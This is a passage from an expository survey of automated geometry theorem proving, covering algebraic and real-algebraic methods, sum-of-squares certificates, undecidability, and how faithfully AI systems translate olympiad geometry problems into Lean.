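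An algebraic prover may also be able to settle a theorem that mentions order, if the order turns out not to matter. Sato (2015), in *初等幾何学の階層付けと自動定理証明*, a paper on the levels of elementary geometry, discusses an olympiad problem from 2013. The problem assumes that a triangle ABC is acute and that a point W lies strictly between B and C, and asks for a proof that three other points lie on one line. Sato dropped both assumptions and proved the same conclusion over the complex numbers, provided that W is neither B nor C and that the angles at B and C are not right angles, which makes the theorem more general than the original. Of the five programs for real inequalities that he cites, only one could handle the problem with its order conditions included.

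The method fails when the conclusion really depends on the order.

### One equation for two bisectors

If a right angle has its vertex at the origin and its sides along the axes, a point (x, y) on its bisector is equally far from both axes, so x² = y². This equation factorises as (x − y)(x + y) = 0, so it describes two lines, the inner bisector y = x and the outer bisector y = −x. The condition xy ≥ 0 would select the inner bisector, but it is an inequality.

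A triangle therefore has four points that satisfy the equations for its incentre, the centre of the circle inside the triangle that touches all three sides. For the triangle with corners A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 3), these points are (1, 1), (6, 6), (3, −3) and (−2, 2). Only (1, 1) is inside the triangle. The other three are the excentres, which are also equally far from the three side lines.

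Whether this causes trouble depends on how the user words the theorem. *GeoGebra Tools with Proof Capabilities* (Kovács and Sólyom-Gecse, 2016) gives the example of asking GeoGebra, a program for school geometry, to prove that the three inner angle bisectors of a triangle meet at one point. The equation for each inner bisector also allows the outer bisector at the same vertex. The inner bisectors at A and B and the outer bisector at C don't share a point, so the prover rejects a true theorem.

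In a different version, D is the point where the bisectors at A and B meet, and the conclusion is that CD makes equal angles with the two sides at C. All four points satisfy this if angles that differ by a half-turn count as equal. The prover in *Automated proving in planar geometry based on the complex number identity method* (2025) settled this version in 141 milliseconds.

No such rewording helps with a theorem that is true only of the incentre. Euler's formula says that d² = R² − 2Rr, where R is the radius of the circle through the triangle's corners, r is the radius of the inscribed circle, and d is the distance between their centres. In the example, R = 2.5, r = 1 and the larger circle is centred at (2, 1.5), so both sides equal 1.25. For the excentre (6, 6), whose circle has radius 6, the left side is 36.25 and the right side is −23.75, because the formula for excentres has a plus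 sign instead of a minus. From the equations alone, a prover can establish only (d² − R²)² = 4R²r², which holds for both the incentre and the excentres.

An ambiguous conclusion has the opposite effect, since the prover then accepts a theorem weaker than the one intended. Let a, b and c be the lengths of BC, CA and AB. The equation a + b = c says that C lies on the segment AB. Since coordinates give only the squares of lengths, the classical translation, which Brown, Kovács and Vajda (2022), in *Supporting Proving and Discovering Geometric Inequalities in GeoGebra by using Tarski*, quote, is

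(a + b − c)(b + c − a)(c + a − b)(a + b + c) = 0.

By Heron's formula, the left side is 16 times the square of the triangle's area. It is zero whenever the three points lie on one line, in any order. A proof of this equation therefore shows that C lies on the line AB, but not that it lies on the segment AB.

Other pairs of figures also share an equation. The equation 4x² + 2x − 1 = 0 is meant to give the cosine of the angle in a regular pentagon, but its second solution gives the five-pointed star. An ellipse and a hyperbola with the same foci and a common point have the same equation once the lengths are squared.

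### Theorems true on only some components

The solutions of the hypotheses often fall into pieces called irreducible components. For example, the two bisectors are the components of x² = y². A component is degenerate if it forces a relation between coordinates that are supposed to be free.

Kovács, Recio and Vélez (2018), in *Detecting truth, just on parts*, call a theorem generally true if its conclusion holds throughout every non-degenerate component, generally false if it holds throughout none, and "true on parts, false on parts" if it holds throughout some but not others. The chord example, in which P could also be the point A, was of this last type.

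Kovács and colleagues give an example with two circles of radius √3 centred at A = (0, 0) and B = (2, 0). The circles cross at (1, √2) and (1, −√2). Let E and F each be one of these crossing points. The claim that AE is parallel to BF is true if E and F are different points and false if they are the same point. The equations for E and F are identical, so they allow both cases. A user could make the claim true by using √2 to specify two different points exactly, but Kovács and colleagues consider calculations with such roots unrealistic in practice.

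Provers can detect this situation without factorising. The program adds the equation zg = 1 to the hypotheses, which forces g to be non-zero, and eliminates all variables except the free ones. If a non-zero polynomial remains, the conclusion can fail only where that polynomial is zero, so the theorem is generally true. The program then repeats the elimination with g = 0 in place of zg = 1. If a non-zero polynomial remains, the theorem is generally false. If neither elimination leaves a non-zero polynomial, the theorem is true on parts.

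Brown, Kovács and colleagues compare this test with a method for real numbers in *Towards Detection of Partial Truth via Real Geometry*. Suppose A is at 0 on a number line, B at 1 and C at c. The lengths p = AC and q = CB satisfy p² = c² and q² = (1 − c)², which gives four components, p = ±c with q = ±(1 − c). The claim p + q = 1 holds throughout only one of them, where p = c and q = 1 − c. The complex method can find that component but can't determine which positions of C it describes. The real method can also use p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0, and it returns the correct condition, equivalent to 0 ≤ c ≤ 1.

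Sato's example is a theorem of Steiner. If an equilateral triangle is built on each side of a triangle ABC, and each new corner is joined to the opposite corner of ABC, the three joining lines meet at one point, provided that the new triangles all point outwards or all point inwards. The equations also allow a mixture of outward and inward triangles, so a Gröbner basis calculation rejects the theorem. Sato split the hypotheses into components and found one that covers exactly the all-outward and all-inward arrangements. On that component, the same calculation proves the theorem.

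This proof also has a certificate, but it covers only that component. Someone must still show that the intended figure belongs to that component, which again requires information about sides.

### Complex solutions of real problems

Even when order isn't involved, Wu's method and Gröbner bases can reject a true theorem because they test whether it holds for all complex values of the coordinates, not only real ones. As Marić and colleagues explain, Wu's main insight was that remarkably many geometric theorems pass this stricter test.

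Some statements are true for real numbers but false for complex numbers. For example, if x² + y² = 0 and both numbers are real, then x = 0. But x = 1 and y = i, where i² = −1, also solve the equation. In geometry, x² + y² is the squared distance from the origin to the point (x, y). An algebraic prover works over the complex numbers, so it rejects the statement that two points at distance zero are the same point.

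No cofactor identity can prove this statement. At x = 1, y = i, every multiple of x² + y² is zero, while every power of x is 1. *A Reverse Mathematical Analysis of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz and Basis Theorem* (2024) notes that Hilbert's correspondence between equations and their solutions fails over the real numbers, although a separate real version exists. In its usual form, this real version allows extra squares on the left side of the certificate:

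g²ʳ + s₁² + … + sₙ² = q₁h₁ + … + qₖhₖ.

When the hypotheses are zero, the squares add up to zero. Squares of real numbers are never negative, so each square in the sum must be zero, and therefore g is zero. In the example, g = x, s₁ = y and the certificate is x² + y² = h₁.

Wrong rejections of this type seem to be uncommon. Buchholtz quotes a rough estimate by Chou that in maybe 95 per cent of interesting statements, the real figures have as many degrees of freedom as the complex solutions. Those statements are generally true over the real numbers exactly when they are generally true over the complex numbers.

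Complex solutions also explain some strange conditions. A complex line can be perpendicular to itself, such as the line in the direction (1, i). For Simson's theorem with A = (0, 0) and C = (u₂, u₃), one of the conditions Buchholtz obtains is u₂² + u₃² ≠ 0. For real triangles, this requires only that A and C are different points.

### What Tarski's procedure adds

Euler's inequality is R ≥ 2r, where R is a triangle's circumradius and r its inradius. It follows from Euler's formula d² = R(R − 2r), where d is the distance between the circumcenter and incenter, because d² can't be negative. Wu's method doesn't cover this statement because its conclusion is an inequality rather than an equation.

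Tarski's procedure covers any statement about real numbers that combines polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". It works by quantifier elimination, which replaces a statement containing "for all x" or "there is an x" with an equivalent one that doesn't mention x. For example, "there is a real x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. Once all the variables have been eliminated, only comparisons of known numbers remain, such as 3 > 0.

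The obstacle is the amount of computation. According to *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Macaulay2* (2025), no finite tower of exponents bounds the computation that Tarski's original algorithm may need. In 1975 George Collins proposed a faster algorithm, cylindrical algebraic decomposition. It divides space into cells where none of the problem's polynomials changes sign, so testing one point in a cell settles the whole cell.

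For the circle x² + y² = 1, the algorithm first cuts the x-axis at −1 and 1, where the number of points on the circle above a given x changes. It then cuts the strips and lines above those pieces wherever they meet the circle, which gives 13 cells. The region x > 1 is a single cell. The polynomial x² + y² − 1 equals 3 at the cell's sample point (2, 0), so it is positive in the whole cell, which proves that no point of the circle has x > 1.

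The running time of Collins's method grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. If it grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, three variables need 256 steps and six need about 18 quintillion. Makowsky (2017), in *Can one design a geometry engine?*, explains that double exponential growth is unavoidable for statements that alternate freely between "for all" and "there is". Checking an ordinary geometry theorem only requires deciding whether a counterexample exists, and researchers have found algorithms that do this with a single exponential bound.

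Programs can often solve problems from school geometry. Brown, Kovács and Vajda connected GeoGebra to Tarski, a program that simplifies the formulas before decomposing space. With a 30-second limit, it solved 117 of 131 problems about comparing two quantities and 35 of 46 direct proofs. It can also find the best constant in an inequality, for example that a² + b² > c²/2 in every triangle. Another version took six seconds to prove Viviani's theorem, which says that the distances from a point inside an equilateral triangle to the three sides always have the same sum. The conclusion is an equation, but the theorem needs the assumption that the point is inside the triangle.

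The method soon reaches its limit on harder inequalities. *Symbolic Comparison of Geometric Quantities in GeoGebra* (2022) reports that the Tarski program proved Euler's inequality within a minute but could not yet prove the Erdős–Mordell inequality for general triangles. The Erdős–Mordell inequality states that for any point inside a triangle, the distances to the corners add up to at least twice the sum of the distances to the sides. Brown and colleagues call complex methods "imperfect but feasible" and real methods "perfect but infeasible".

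True universal statements are also harder to certify with cylindrical decomposition. The method doesn't normally produce a short identity, so a sceptic has to trust the program or repeat the decomposition. A false universal statement can be refuted with the coordinates of one counterexample. *MechGeo* usually does this and has Lean check the result.

The GeoGebra version in *Towards Detection of Partial Truth via Real Geometry* reports "true" even if a statement holds only for a sizeable share of figures, so the word can mislead. For a triangle ABC, both AB² + BC² > AC² and its negation count as true under this rule, because the angle at B is acute in some triangles and not in others. The output includes a marker for partial truth, but the user has to notice it.

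### Sum-of-squares certificates

Some inequalities do have a certificate. Euler's is a good example. Let a, b and c be the sides of a triangle, s half their sum, and x = s − a, y = s − b and z = s − c. These three numbers are positive, because any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. The standard formulas for the two radii give

R/(2r) = abc/(8xyz).

Since a = y + z, b = z + x and c = x + y, Euler's inequality says that (x + y)(y + z)(z + x) ≥ 8xyz. The certificate is the identity

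(x + y)(y + z)(z + x) − 8xyz = x(y − z)² + y(z − x)² + z(x − y)².

Every term on the right is a positive number times a square, so the left side can't be negative. For the triangle with sides 5, 3 and 4, we have x = 1, y = 3 and z = 2, and both sides of the identity equal 12.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IneqAgent*, use the general form of this certificate. To prove p ≥ 0 wherever g₁, …, gₘ are non-negative and h₁, …, hₖ are zero, their program looks for an identity

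p = σ₀ + g₁σ₁ + … + gₘσₘ + q₁h₁ + … + qₖhₖ,

in which each σ is a sum of squares of polynomials. The multipliers q may be any polynomials, as in a cofactor identity. In Euler's inequality, x, y and z play the part of the g's, their multipliers are single squares, and σ₀ is zero.

Finding the squares is a numerical search. *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations* (Zuo, Zhao et al., 2026) describes the standard approach for a polynomial f of degree 2d. If the vector v lists all products of the variables up to degree d, then f is a sum of squares exactly when f = vᵀGv for some symmetric matrix G with no negative eigenvalues. Comparing coefficients gives linear equations for the entries of G, and an optimisation program looks for a G that satisfies them and has no negative eigenvalues.

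For polynomials of degree four, G has 10 rows with three variables and 66 with ten. For degree six and ten variables, it has 286 rows.

The optimiser returns decimals that satisfy the identity only approximately, so they are not a proof. A second program improves the numbers and converts them to exact fractions, and Lean can then check the result. Zuo and colleagues trained a language model to guess the approximate squares instead of using the optimiser, and proved inequalities in up to ten variables.

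He and colleagues' system combines this search with other kinds of certificate. One of them applies when all variables are non-negative. In Euler's inequality, suppose that x ≥ y ≥ z and write z = t₃, y = t₂ + t₃ and x = t₁ + t₂ + t₃. The difference of the two sides becomes

t₁²t₂ + 3t₁t₂² + 2t₂³ + 2t₁²t₃ + 2t₁t₂t₃ + 2t₂²t₃.

All the coefficients are positive and none of the t's is negative, so the inequality holds. The other five orders of x, y and z give the same expression. When a language model chose the intermediate steps, the system solved 175 of 186 inequality problems. Lean checked each complete proof against the original statement.

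A failed search, however, does not settle whether the inequality is true. The polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, which Theodore Motzkin published in 1967, is never negative but is not a sum of squares. Multiplying it by x² + y² + 1, which is always positive, gives a sum of squares and so certifies the inequality. In general, the required multiplier may have a much higher degree than the original polynomial, and a program has to limit its search, so it may miss the multiplier.

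Researchers now use these certificates beyond competition problems. *Insertion and expansion of cylinders around the unit ball* (2026) proves a step in a geometry argument by writing a positive multiple of one polynomial as a combination of two others with sums of squares as multipliers. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) reports that AI systems produced both the certificates and the Lean proof.

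### Any number of points, and whole numbers

Even Tarski's procedure needs a fixed list of real variables. The Sylvester–Gallai theorem says that if finitely many points don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. For seven points, this is a statement about 14 coordinates, which the procedure could settle in principle. The full theorem covers every number of points, so it has no fixed list of coordinates. Checking each number in turn would never finish, so a proof needs induction or another argument that covers all cases together. Wu's method would already fail at nine points, because a plane with complex coordinates contains nine points, not all on one line, such that every line through two of them passes through a third.

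Real algebra cannot express the condition that a number is whole, for a different reason. Any combination of polynomial equations and inequalities in one real variable holds on finitely many intervals and single points. The whole numbers are infinitely many separate points, so no such combination describes them. Tarski's procedure therefore does not cover theorems about triangles with whole-number sides, even those that concern only one triangle at a time.

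No other procedure can decide all statements about whole numbers. The reason goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If such a program existed, we could write another that applies it to its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The rest of the argument translates programs into arithmetic:

1. A complete run of a program is a finite list of memory states, and each state can be written as a number.
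2. A single whole number can encode a finite list. For example, 2³ · 3⁵ · 5² encodes the list 3, 5, 2.
3. Addition and multiplication are enough to express that each state in the list follows from the previous one.
4. "This program stops" therefore becomes "there is a whole number that encodes a complete run of this program". A procedure that decided every such statement would contradict Turing's theorem.

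In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The kind of statement that Wu's method decides over the complex numbers is therefore undecidable over the whole numbers.

Using rational coordinates doesn't avoid the problem. Makowsky cites Julia Robinson's 1949 proof that no procedure can decide every statement about the rational numbers when "for all" and "there is" may be used freely.

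Statements about arbitrary finite sets of points are undecidable too, because they can describe whole numbers. We call a finite set of numbers a ladder if each member is either 0 or exactly 1 more than another member. Because the set is finite, stepping down by 1 from any member must eventually reach 0. So a real number is a non-negative whole number exactly when it belongs to some ladder.

If a class of statements is undecidable, no program can settle every statement in it. People and language models can still prove individual theorems, as people did with Fermat's Last Theorem, and a proof assistant can check the proofs.

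The table lists the methods by type of statement. The costs are for finding a proof.

| Type of statement | Method | Certificate | Practical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations and "not equal" conditions imply an equation, for complex coordinates too | Wu's method or Gröbner bases | cofactor identity | often seconds, but some polynomials exceed the computer's memory |
| The same form, but true on only some components | splitting the hypotheses into components | cofactor identity for one component, plus proof that the figure belongs to it | higher, because of the splitting |
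| The same form, but true only for real coordinates | real quantifier elimination, or a search for squares | cofactor identity with added squares, if the search finds one | can grow very quickly with the number of variables |
| Polynomial inequality | sum-of-squares search | exact identity with squares | grows with variables and degree, and a failed search settles nothing |
| Any statement of real algebra with a fixed number of points | cylindrical algebraic decomposition | a counterexample if a universal statement is false, usually nothing short if it is true | often seconds for school problems, doubly exponential at worst |
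| Any number of points | a proof by a person or a model, often by induction | formal proof in a proof assistant | no general procedure exists |
| Whole numbers | a proof by a person or a model | formal proof, or the solution itself if the claim is that one exists | no general procedure exists |

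## Does the formal statement say what the original problem said?

A proof that passes Lean's kernel establishes the formal statement exactly as written, even if that statement differs from the intended theorem. For example, AlphaGeometry's proof for the 2004 olympiad problem shows that P lies on the line BC, but not that it lies on the side BC.

### Where translations go wrong

Geometry problems are full of phrases like "D lies on BC". *MechGeo*, which presents a system that translates geometry problems into Lean and then tries to prove them, distinguishes three formal readings of this one:

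| Reading | Positions it allows |
|---|---|
| collinear | anywhere on the line through B and C |
| weakly between | on the segment, including its ends |
| strictly between | on the segment, but not at B or C |

Lean compiles all three. If B and C are the same point, the first reading is true of every D, so a translator often has to add the condition that B and C are different, which the original problem rarely states. Many of Mathlib's geometric definitions still apply to collapsed figures, so Lean gives no error when such a condition is missing.

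How a problem is read can change its answer. *Euclean* (2026), which describes another system for translating geometry into Lean, includes a contest problem about three equilateral triangles. Triangles HOW and BOW have side length 7 and share the side OW. Triangle DAH has side length 2, and D, A and B lie on a line in that order. The problem asks for BA. Since H and B are opposite corners of a rhombus, HB² = 147. The angle HAB is 120°, so the law of cosines gives BA² + 2·BA + 4 = 147, and BA = 11. If a translation required only that D, A and B lie on one line, the theorem "BA = 11" would be false, because D could also be between A and B. The angle would then be 60°, the equation would be BA² − 2·BA + 4 = 147, and BA would be 13.

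Diagrams supply other assumptions. To construct an equilateral triangle on AB, Euclid draws circles of radius AB around A and B and uses a point where they cross. Murphy, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* that he never proves they cross. In Mathlib, someone has to supply the missing condition. Circles with positive radii r₁ and r₂ cross if the distance d between their centres satisfies |r₁ − r₂| < d < r₁ + r₂. Here both radii and the distance equal AB, so the condition is 0 < AB < 2AB, which is easy to prove once someone notices it is needed.

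*LeanGeo* (2025), which presents a library of 260 geometry theorems in Lean, notes that a Lean proof has to cover every arrangement of the points that the formal statement allows, whereas written proofs and AlphaGeometry usually consider only one.

### How MechGeo writes the statement

In *MechGeo*, published in August 2026, the language model describes the problem in GeoIR, a small language for declaring points, constructing new ones and stating relations between them. An ordinary program then translates each GeoIR expression into Lean using a fixed table, which people can check once instead of checking new Lean code for every problem. The model still chooses the GeoIR expressions, so it can still encode the wrong reading of the problem.

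Some relations in GeoIR come in two versions. "parallelogram A B C D" requires only that AB is parallel to CD and AD to CB, and a zero-length segment counts as parallel to everything. The version with an exclamation mark, "parallelogram! A B C D", also requires that A, B and C don't lie on one line.

The system looks for errors such as undeclared points, and Lean checks that the translated statement is well formed. A second language model then compares the statement with the original problem and labels it consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent, which counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. The overall score is

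0.7 × (judge's score) + 0.3 × (share of the declared points that the problem's text mentions),

and a statement passes if it scores at least 0.6. A consistent statement therefore always passes and an inconsistent one never does. A partially consistent one passes if the text mentions at least five-sixths of its points, which seems lenient, since the judge has already found something wrong with it. The model has up to four rounds to repair a statement that fails.

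The developers tested seven language models on 200 problems each. With GeoIR, 1,354 of the 1,400 statements compiled, compared with 513 when the models wrote Lean directly in one attempt.

### Proof or counterexample

The prover receives only the Lean statement. It first plans a proof in geometric terms and then converts individual steps into polynomials where that helps. Converting a whole problem at once can produce a system too large to solve.

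Problem 1 of the 2008 International Mathematical Olympiad shows the difference. The altitudes of an acute triangle ABC meet at H. For each side, the circle centred at the side's midpoint and passing through H cuts the line containing that side at two points. The problem is to prove that all six points lie on one circle. Written as a single algebraic problem, it has 16 quadratic equations in 22 variables.

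The prover's plan is to show that the six points are equally far from O, the centre of the circle through A, B and C. Let M be the midpoint of BC, and let A₁ be one of the two points on the line BC. Since OM is perpendicular to BC, Pythagoras's theorem gives OA₁² = OM² + MA₁². MA₁ and MH are radii of the same circle, so OA₁² = OM² + MH². This step involves only five points, so it needs ten variables, three equations and the condition that B and C are different. The same argument works for the other five of the six points.

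It remains to show that OM² + MH² is the same for all three sides. If O is the origin and R is the distance from O to the corners, the sum is 2R² + A·B + B·C + C·A for every side, where A·B is the dot product of the position vectors of A and B.

The rules that convert geometry into polynomials are equivalences proved in Lean, so they can't change the meaning of a step. When Lean's own methods fail to prove an equation, a computer algebra system (Singular or SymPy) searches for a cofactor identity, which Lean then checks. The prover handles inequalities inside Lean.

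If the statement seems false, the prover looks for a counterexample, usually coordinates that satisfy every assumption but not the conclusion, and proves in Lean that the counterexample is valid. A separate verifier accepts only a proof of the exact statement or of its negation, and rejects files with gaps or unapproved axioms.

To measure how much the algebra contributes, the developers removed parts of the prover and tested it on 200 translated problems and 31 statements based on the Putnam competition for university students. Each run used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and allowed two hours per problem.

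| Version of the prover | Statements proved out of 231 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 73 |
| Without outside computer algebra | 29 |
| Without the library for converting geometry to polynomials as well | 19 |

Numina-Lean-Agent, the best of the other provers in the comparison, proved 44 with the same language model. Algebra makes a large difference with this model. With the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol, the complete prover proved 175 of the 231 and refuted 45 others, but the developers didn't repeat the test with parts removed, so it is unclear how much a stronger model depends on the algebra.

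### The audit of 200 translations

Claude Opus 4.8, working through GeoIR, produced a Lean statement that compiled for every one of the 200 problems. Three experts compared these statements with the originals and accepted 157 as faithful by majority vote. The prover, using GPT-5.6-Sol, then tried to settle all 200:

| Experts' judgement | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
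| Faithful | 128 | 22 | 7 | 157 |
| Not faithful | 17 | 23 | 3 | 43 |

If the original problem is a true theorem, as olympiad problems almost always are, a false formal statement can't be a faithful translation of it. The experts therefore missed serious errors in 22 of the 157 statements they accepted, or 14 per cent. *MechGeo* attributes these errors mainly to collapsed figures and to the order of points. People who picture the intended diagram tend to miss other figures the formal statement allows.

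The 17 statements that the experts rejected but the prover proved are more dangerous. They make up 12 per cent of the statements proved, and nothing in Lean's output distinguishes them from the other 128. Searching for counterexamples can't expose these errors, because the formal statements are true, even though they don't match the original problems.

The 200 problems included 43 from past International Mathematical Olympiads. The prover proved 29 of these as translated, and a manual inspection found all 29 translations faithful. The prover refuted the other 14. Experts repaired those translations, usually by adding a missing condition about degenerate figures or the order of points, and the prover then proved all 14.

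Published benchmarks contain errors like these too. Of the 14 geometry statements in Lean-IMO-Bench, a collection by other researchers, the prover proved 12 and refuted two. One of the refuted statements was meant to describe a circle touching two sides of a triangle, but it also allowed the circle to touch their extensions. The other defined T as the second point where two circles meet but didn't rule out that the circles are the same, in which case points all around the circle can count as T.

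Some mismatches are harmless. In Problem 2 of the 2026 olympiad, two points lie strictly inside certain triangles, but the Lean version also allows them on the boundary. The formal theorem assumes less than the original, so its proof also proves the original.

### The collapsed parallelogram

Problem 2 of the 2007 olympiad was one of the 14 that needed repair. In it, ABCD is a parallelogram, and BCED is a quadrilateral whose corners lie on a circle. A line through A meets segment DC at an interior point F and line BC at G. If EF = EG = EC, the line through A bisects angle DAB.

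The prover refuted the Lean version with these points:

A = (1/5, 0), B = C = (1, 0), D = (0, 0), E = (3/4, 1), F = G = (1/2, 0)

| Assumption in the Lean statement | Why these points satisfy it |
|---|---|
| AB is parallel to CD, and AD to CB | A, B, C and D are all on the x-axis, and CB has length zero |
| B, C, E and D lie on one circle | B and C coincide, so there are only three different points, and they form a triangle |
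| F is strictly between D and C | 0 < 1/2 < 1 |
| A, F and G lie on one line | F and G coincide |
| B, C and G lie on one line | B and C coincide |
| EF = EG = EC | each length is √(1/16 + 1) |
| D ≠ A and A ≠ B | their x-coordinates are 0, 1/5 and 1 |

The conclusion is that angles DAF and FAB are equal. But D lies to the left of A, while F and B both lie to the right, so DAF is 180° and FAB is 0°.

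These four points don't form even a flattened parallelogram, since AB has length 4/5 and DC has length 1. The translation expressed "parallelogram" only as two pairs of parallel sides. This forces opposite sides to be equal when the points don't all lie on one line, but it doesn't constrain their lengths when they do. The experts added the condition that A, B and D don't lie on one line, and the prover then proved the theorem. The GeoIR version with the exclamation mark would have had the same effect.

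### Sketching a proof before translating

*Euclean* tries to prevent such errors by having the model sketch an informal proof before it writes the formal statement. Suppose a problem has a point P on BC, and in its sketch the model adds the areas of triangles ABP and ACP to get the area of ABC. This works only if P is between B and C, so the model includes that condition in the Lean statement.

This step reduced the number of attempts that compiled from 500 to 480 out of 960. But when people compared the results on 30 problems, the step had helped in seven cases and hurt in three. The sample is small, but it suggests that the share of statements that compile is a poor guide to faithfulness.

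The method also creates the risk that the model will add an assumption that its sketch needs but the original problem doesn't include. The theorem then becomes too easy, and a search for counterexamples won't reveal the mistake.

Human reviewers judged the first translation faithful for 88 of 180 competition problems. At least one of five translations was faithful for 132 problems, but someone still has to identify it. The developers also used the method to produce 177,597 formal problems and ran the prover Aristotle on 100 statements sampled from their data. Aristotle proved 25 and left 19 undecided. The remaining 56 were false or had become trivial through bad translation. The language model used for these translations dates from 2024, so newer models would probably do better.

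### Comparing with a reference statement

Murphy and colleagues check translations against statements that people have already formalised. Their collection, LeanEuclid, contains 173 such statements, including all 48 propositions in Book I of the *Elements*. The checker tries to derive the translation from the existing formal statement and vice versa, using an SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical and numerical conditions can all hold together. It accepts the translation if both attempts succeed.

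In a sample of 86 translations by GPT-4 models, people considered 19 correct. The checker accepted 16 of those 19 and none of the others. One of the three it rejected from the 19 came from Euclid's eleventh proposition, about drawing a perpendicular to a line AB from a point C on it. The reference statement placed C between A and B, as in Euclid's diagram, but his text doesn't require this.

The test works only if the solver is fairly weak. Any two theorems are logically equivalent, because each follows from any statement. A very powerful solver would therefore accept every theorem as a translation of every other.

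Outside this sample, Murphy and colleagues found one translation that the checker had wrongly accepted. The original problem says that if TU and VW are equal and parallel, with U and W on opposite sides of TV, then triangles TUV and VWT are congruent. The translation assumes that UV and WT are parallel instead. Read as ordinary geometry, this version is false. If T = (0, 0), U = (1, 1), V = (2, 1) and W = (3, 0), its assumptions hold, but UV has length 1 and WT has length 3, so the triangles are not congruent. The formal version seems to be true only because it assigns the line names to the wrong pairs of points. It assumes that two lines never meet, but both pass through V, so no figure satisfies its assumptions.

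The checker needs a correct reference for every problem, so it is useful for comparing translation systems but not for translating a new problem. Lean also can't fully certify the solver's results.

### Checks without a reference

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) combines three checks that don't need a reference. Mei and Douglas developed them for general mathematics, but the same ideas apply to geometry.

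The semantic check uses language models in two ways. One model compares the Lean statement with the original directly. Another translates the Lean code back into English, and a separate model compares this English version with the original. The translator does not see the code's comments because they often contain the original wording, which it could copy instead of translating the code.

The numerical check evaluates the formal statement at sample points, so it can find a false statement even when the translation is perfect. In one collection, it flagged 41 statements that had been labelled correct, and experts found defects in all 41, mostly in the original text. But it can miss an error that affects only isolated points, or a translation that covers fewer cases than the original.

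The vacuity check looks for theorems that are vacuously true, such as those with contradictory assumptions. It replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the finished proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, so the assumptions probably contradict each other. In one case, this check alone found a contradiction that every language model had missed. The check requires a complete proof, and it can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use.

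On three labelled collections, 4.8, 1.9 and 9.2 per cent of the statements that passed all the available checks were wrong. When GPT-5.5 judged the statements alone, the rates were 15.7, 4.4 and 14.8 per cent. Applying all the checks also flagged 45, 38 and 15 per cent of the correct statements. None of these collections focuses on geometry, where collapsed figures are a particular problem.

The table applies the checks to two olympiad errors. The entries are predictions based on how each check works, except for the results for compilation and the counterexample search on the 2007 problem.

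| Check | 2007: "parallelogram" allows collapsed figures | 2004: P is on the line BC instead of the side |
|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles the statement | misses it | misses it |
| Search for a counterexample | finds it | misses it, because the statement is true |
| Comparison with a reference | finds it if the reference excludes collapsed figures | finds it unless the solver can prove the reference by itself |
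| Translation back into English | may miss it, because "both pairs of sides are parallel" sounds right | finds it if the judge notices the change from "side" to "line" |
| Numerical test on random figures | misses it, because random figures rarely collapse | misses it, because P really is on the line |
| Vacuity check | misses it, because the assumptions are consistent | misses it, for the same reason |

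Only a reader, either a person or a language model, can catch an error like the 2004 one in a new problem that has no reference.

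## If a proof assistant accepts the theorem, is the written argument correct?

A proof assistant such as Lean can accept a theorem even if the written argument for it is wrong, because the formal proof may use different steps. Despite this limit, a proof assistant can certify far more than a geometry prover can.

### What a proof assistant adds

Any n lines in the plane, with no two parallel and no three through one point, divide it into 1 + n(n + 1)/2 regions. Tarski's procedure could at best treat one value of n at a time, but a proof by induction covers them all. With no lines there is one region. A line added to n others crosses them at n points, which cut it into n + 1 pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. The number of regions therefore grows by n + 1, as the formula requires.

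Induction is part of Lean's logic, so the kernel can check a formal version of this argument. It can also check proofs about inequalities or whole numbers. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translates set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, into the kind of logic Lean uses, and translates a form of that logic back into set theory with some additional axioms. Mathematicians can therefore expect Lean to express nearly everything they write. A new proof can also use any of the nearly 300,000 theorems already proved in Mathlib.

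The drawback is that no procedure like Wu's method can decide all these statements. If a person or a model fails to find a Lean proof, the theorem may be false or just hard to prove.

AI systems now find many of these proofs. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. announced a Lean proof of the densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions. It was about 500,000 lines long and was later cut to 200,000. On September 8 OpenAI announced a proof, with a Lean version, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

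### Four questions about AI-generated Lean code

In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, proposed four questions for anyone who reads that a theorem "was checked in Lean". The table shows how to answer them and what people found for the Riemann hypothesis. Many of the figures come from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), where the MIT mathematician Sutherland logged his checks.

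| Question | How to answer it | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | read the statement and every definition it uses | experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | build it on one's own computer | all 175,187 modules compiled |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | list the axioms and compare the statements | only Lean's three standard axioms, and two tools confirmed the match |
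| Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? | run other checkers | all accepted it, and one took 28 minutes |

Buzzard's misstated Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't match the real theorem, and is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. A Lean expert can see the mistake in two lines of code. But to know what a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, means, someone would have to read more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain.

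The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. It lists all the groups from which every finite group is built, including some exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification. The formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement is correct was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

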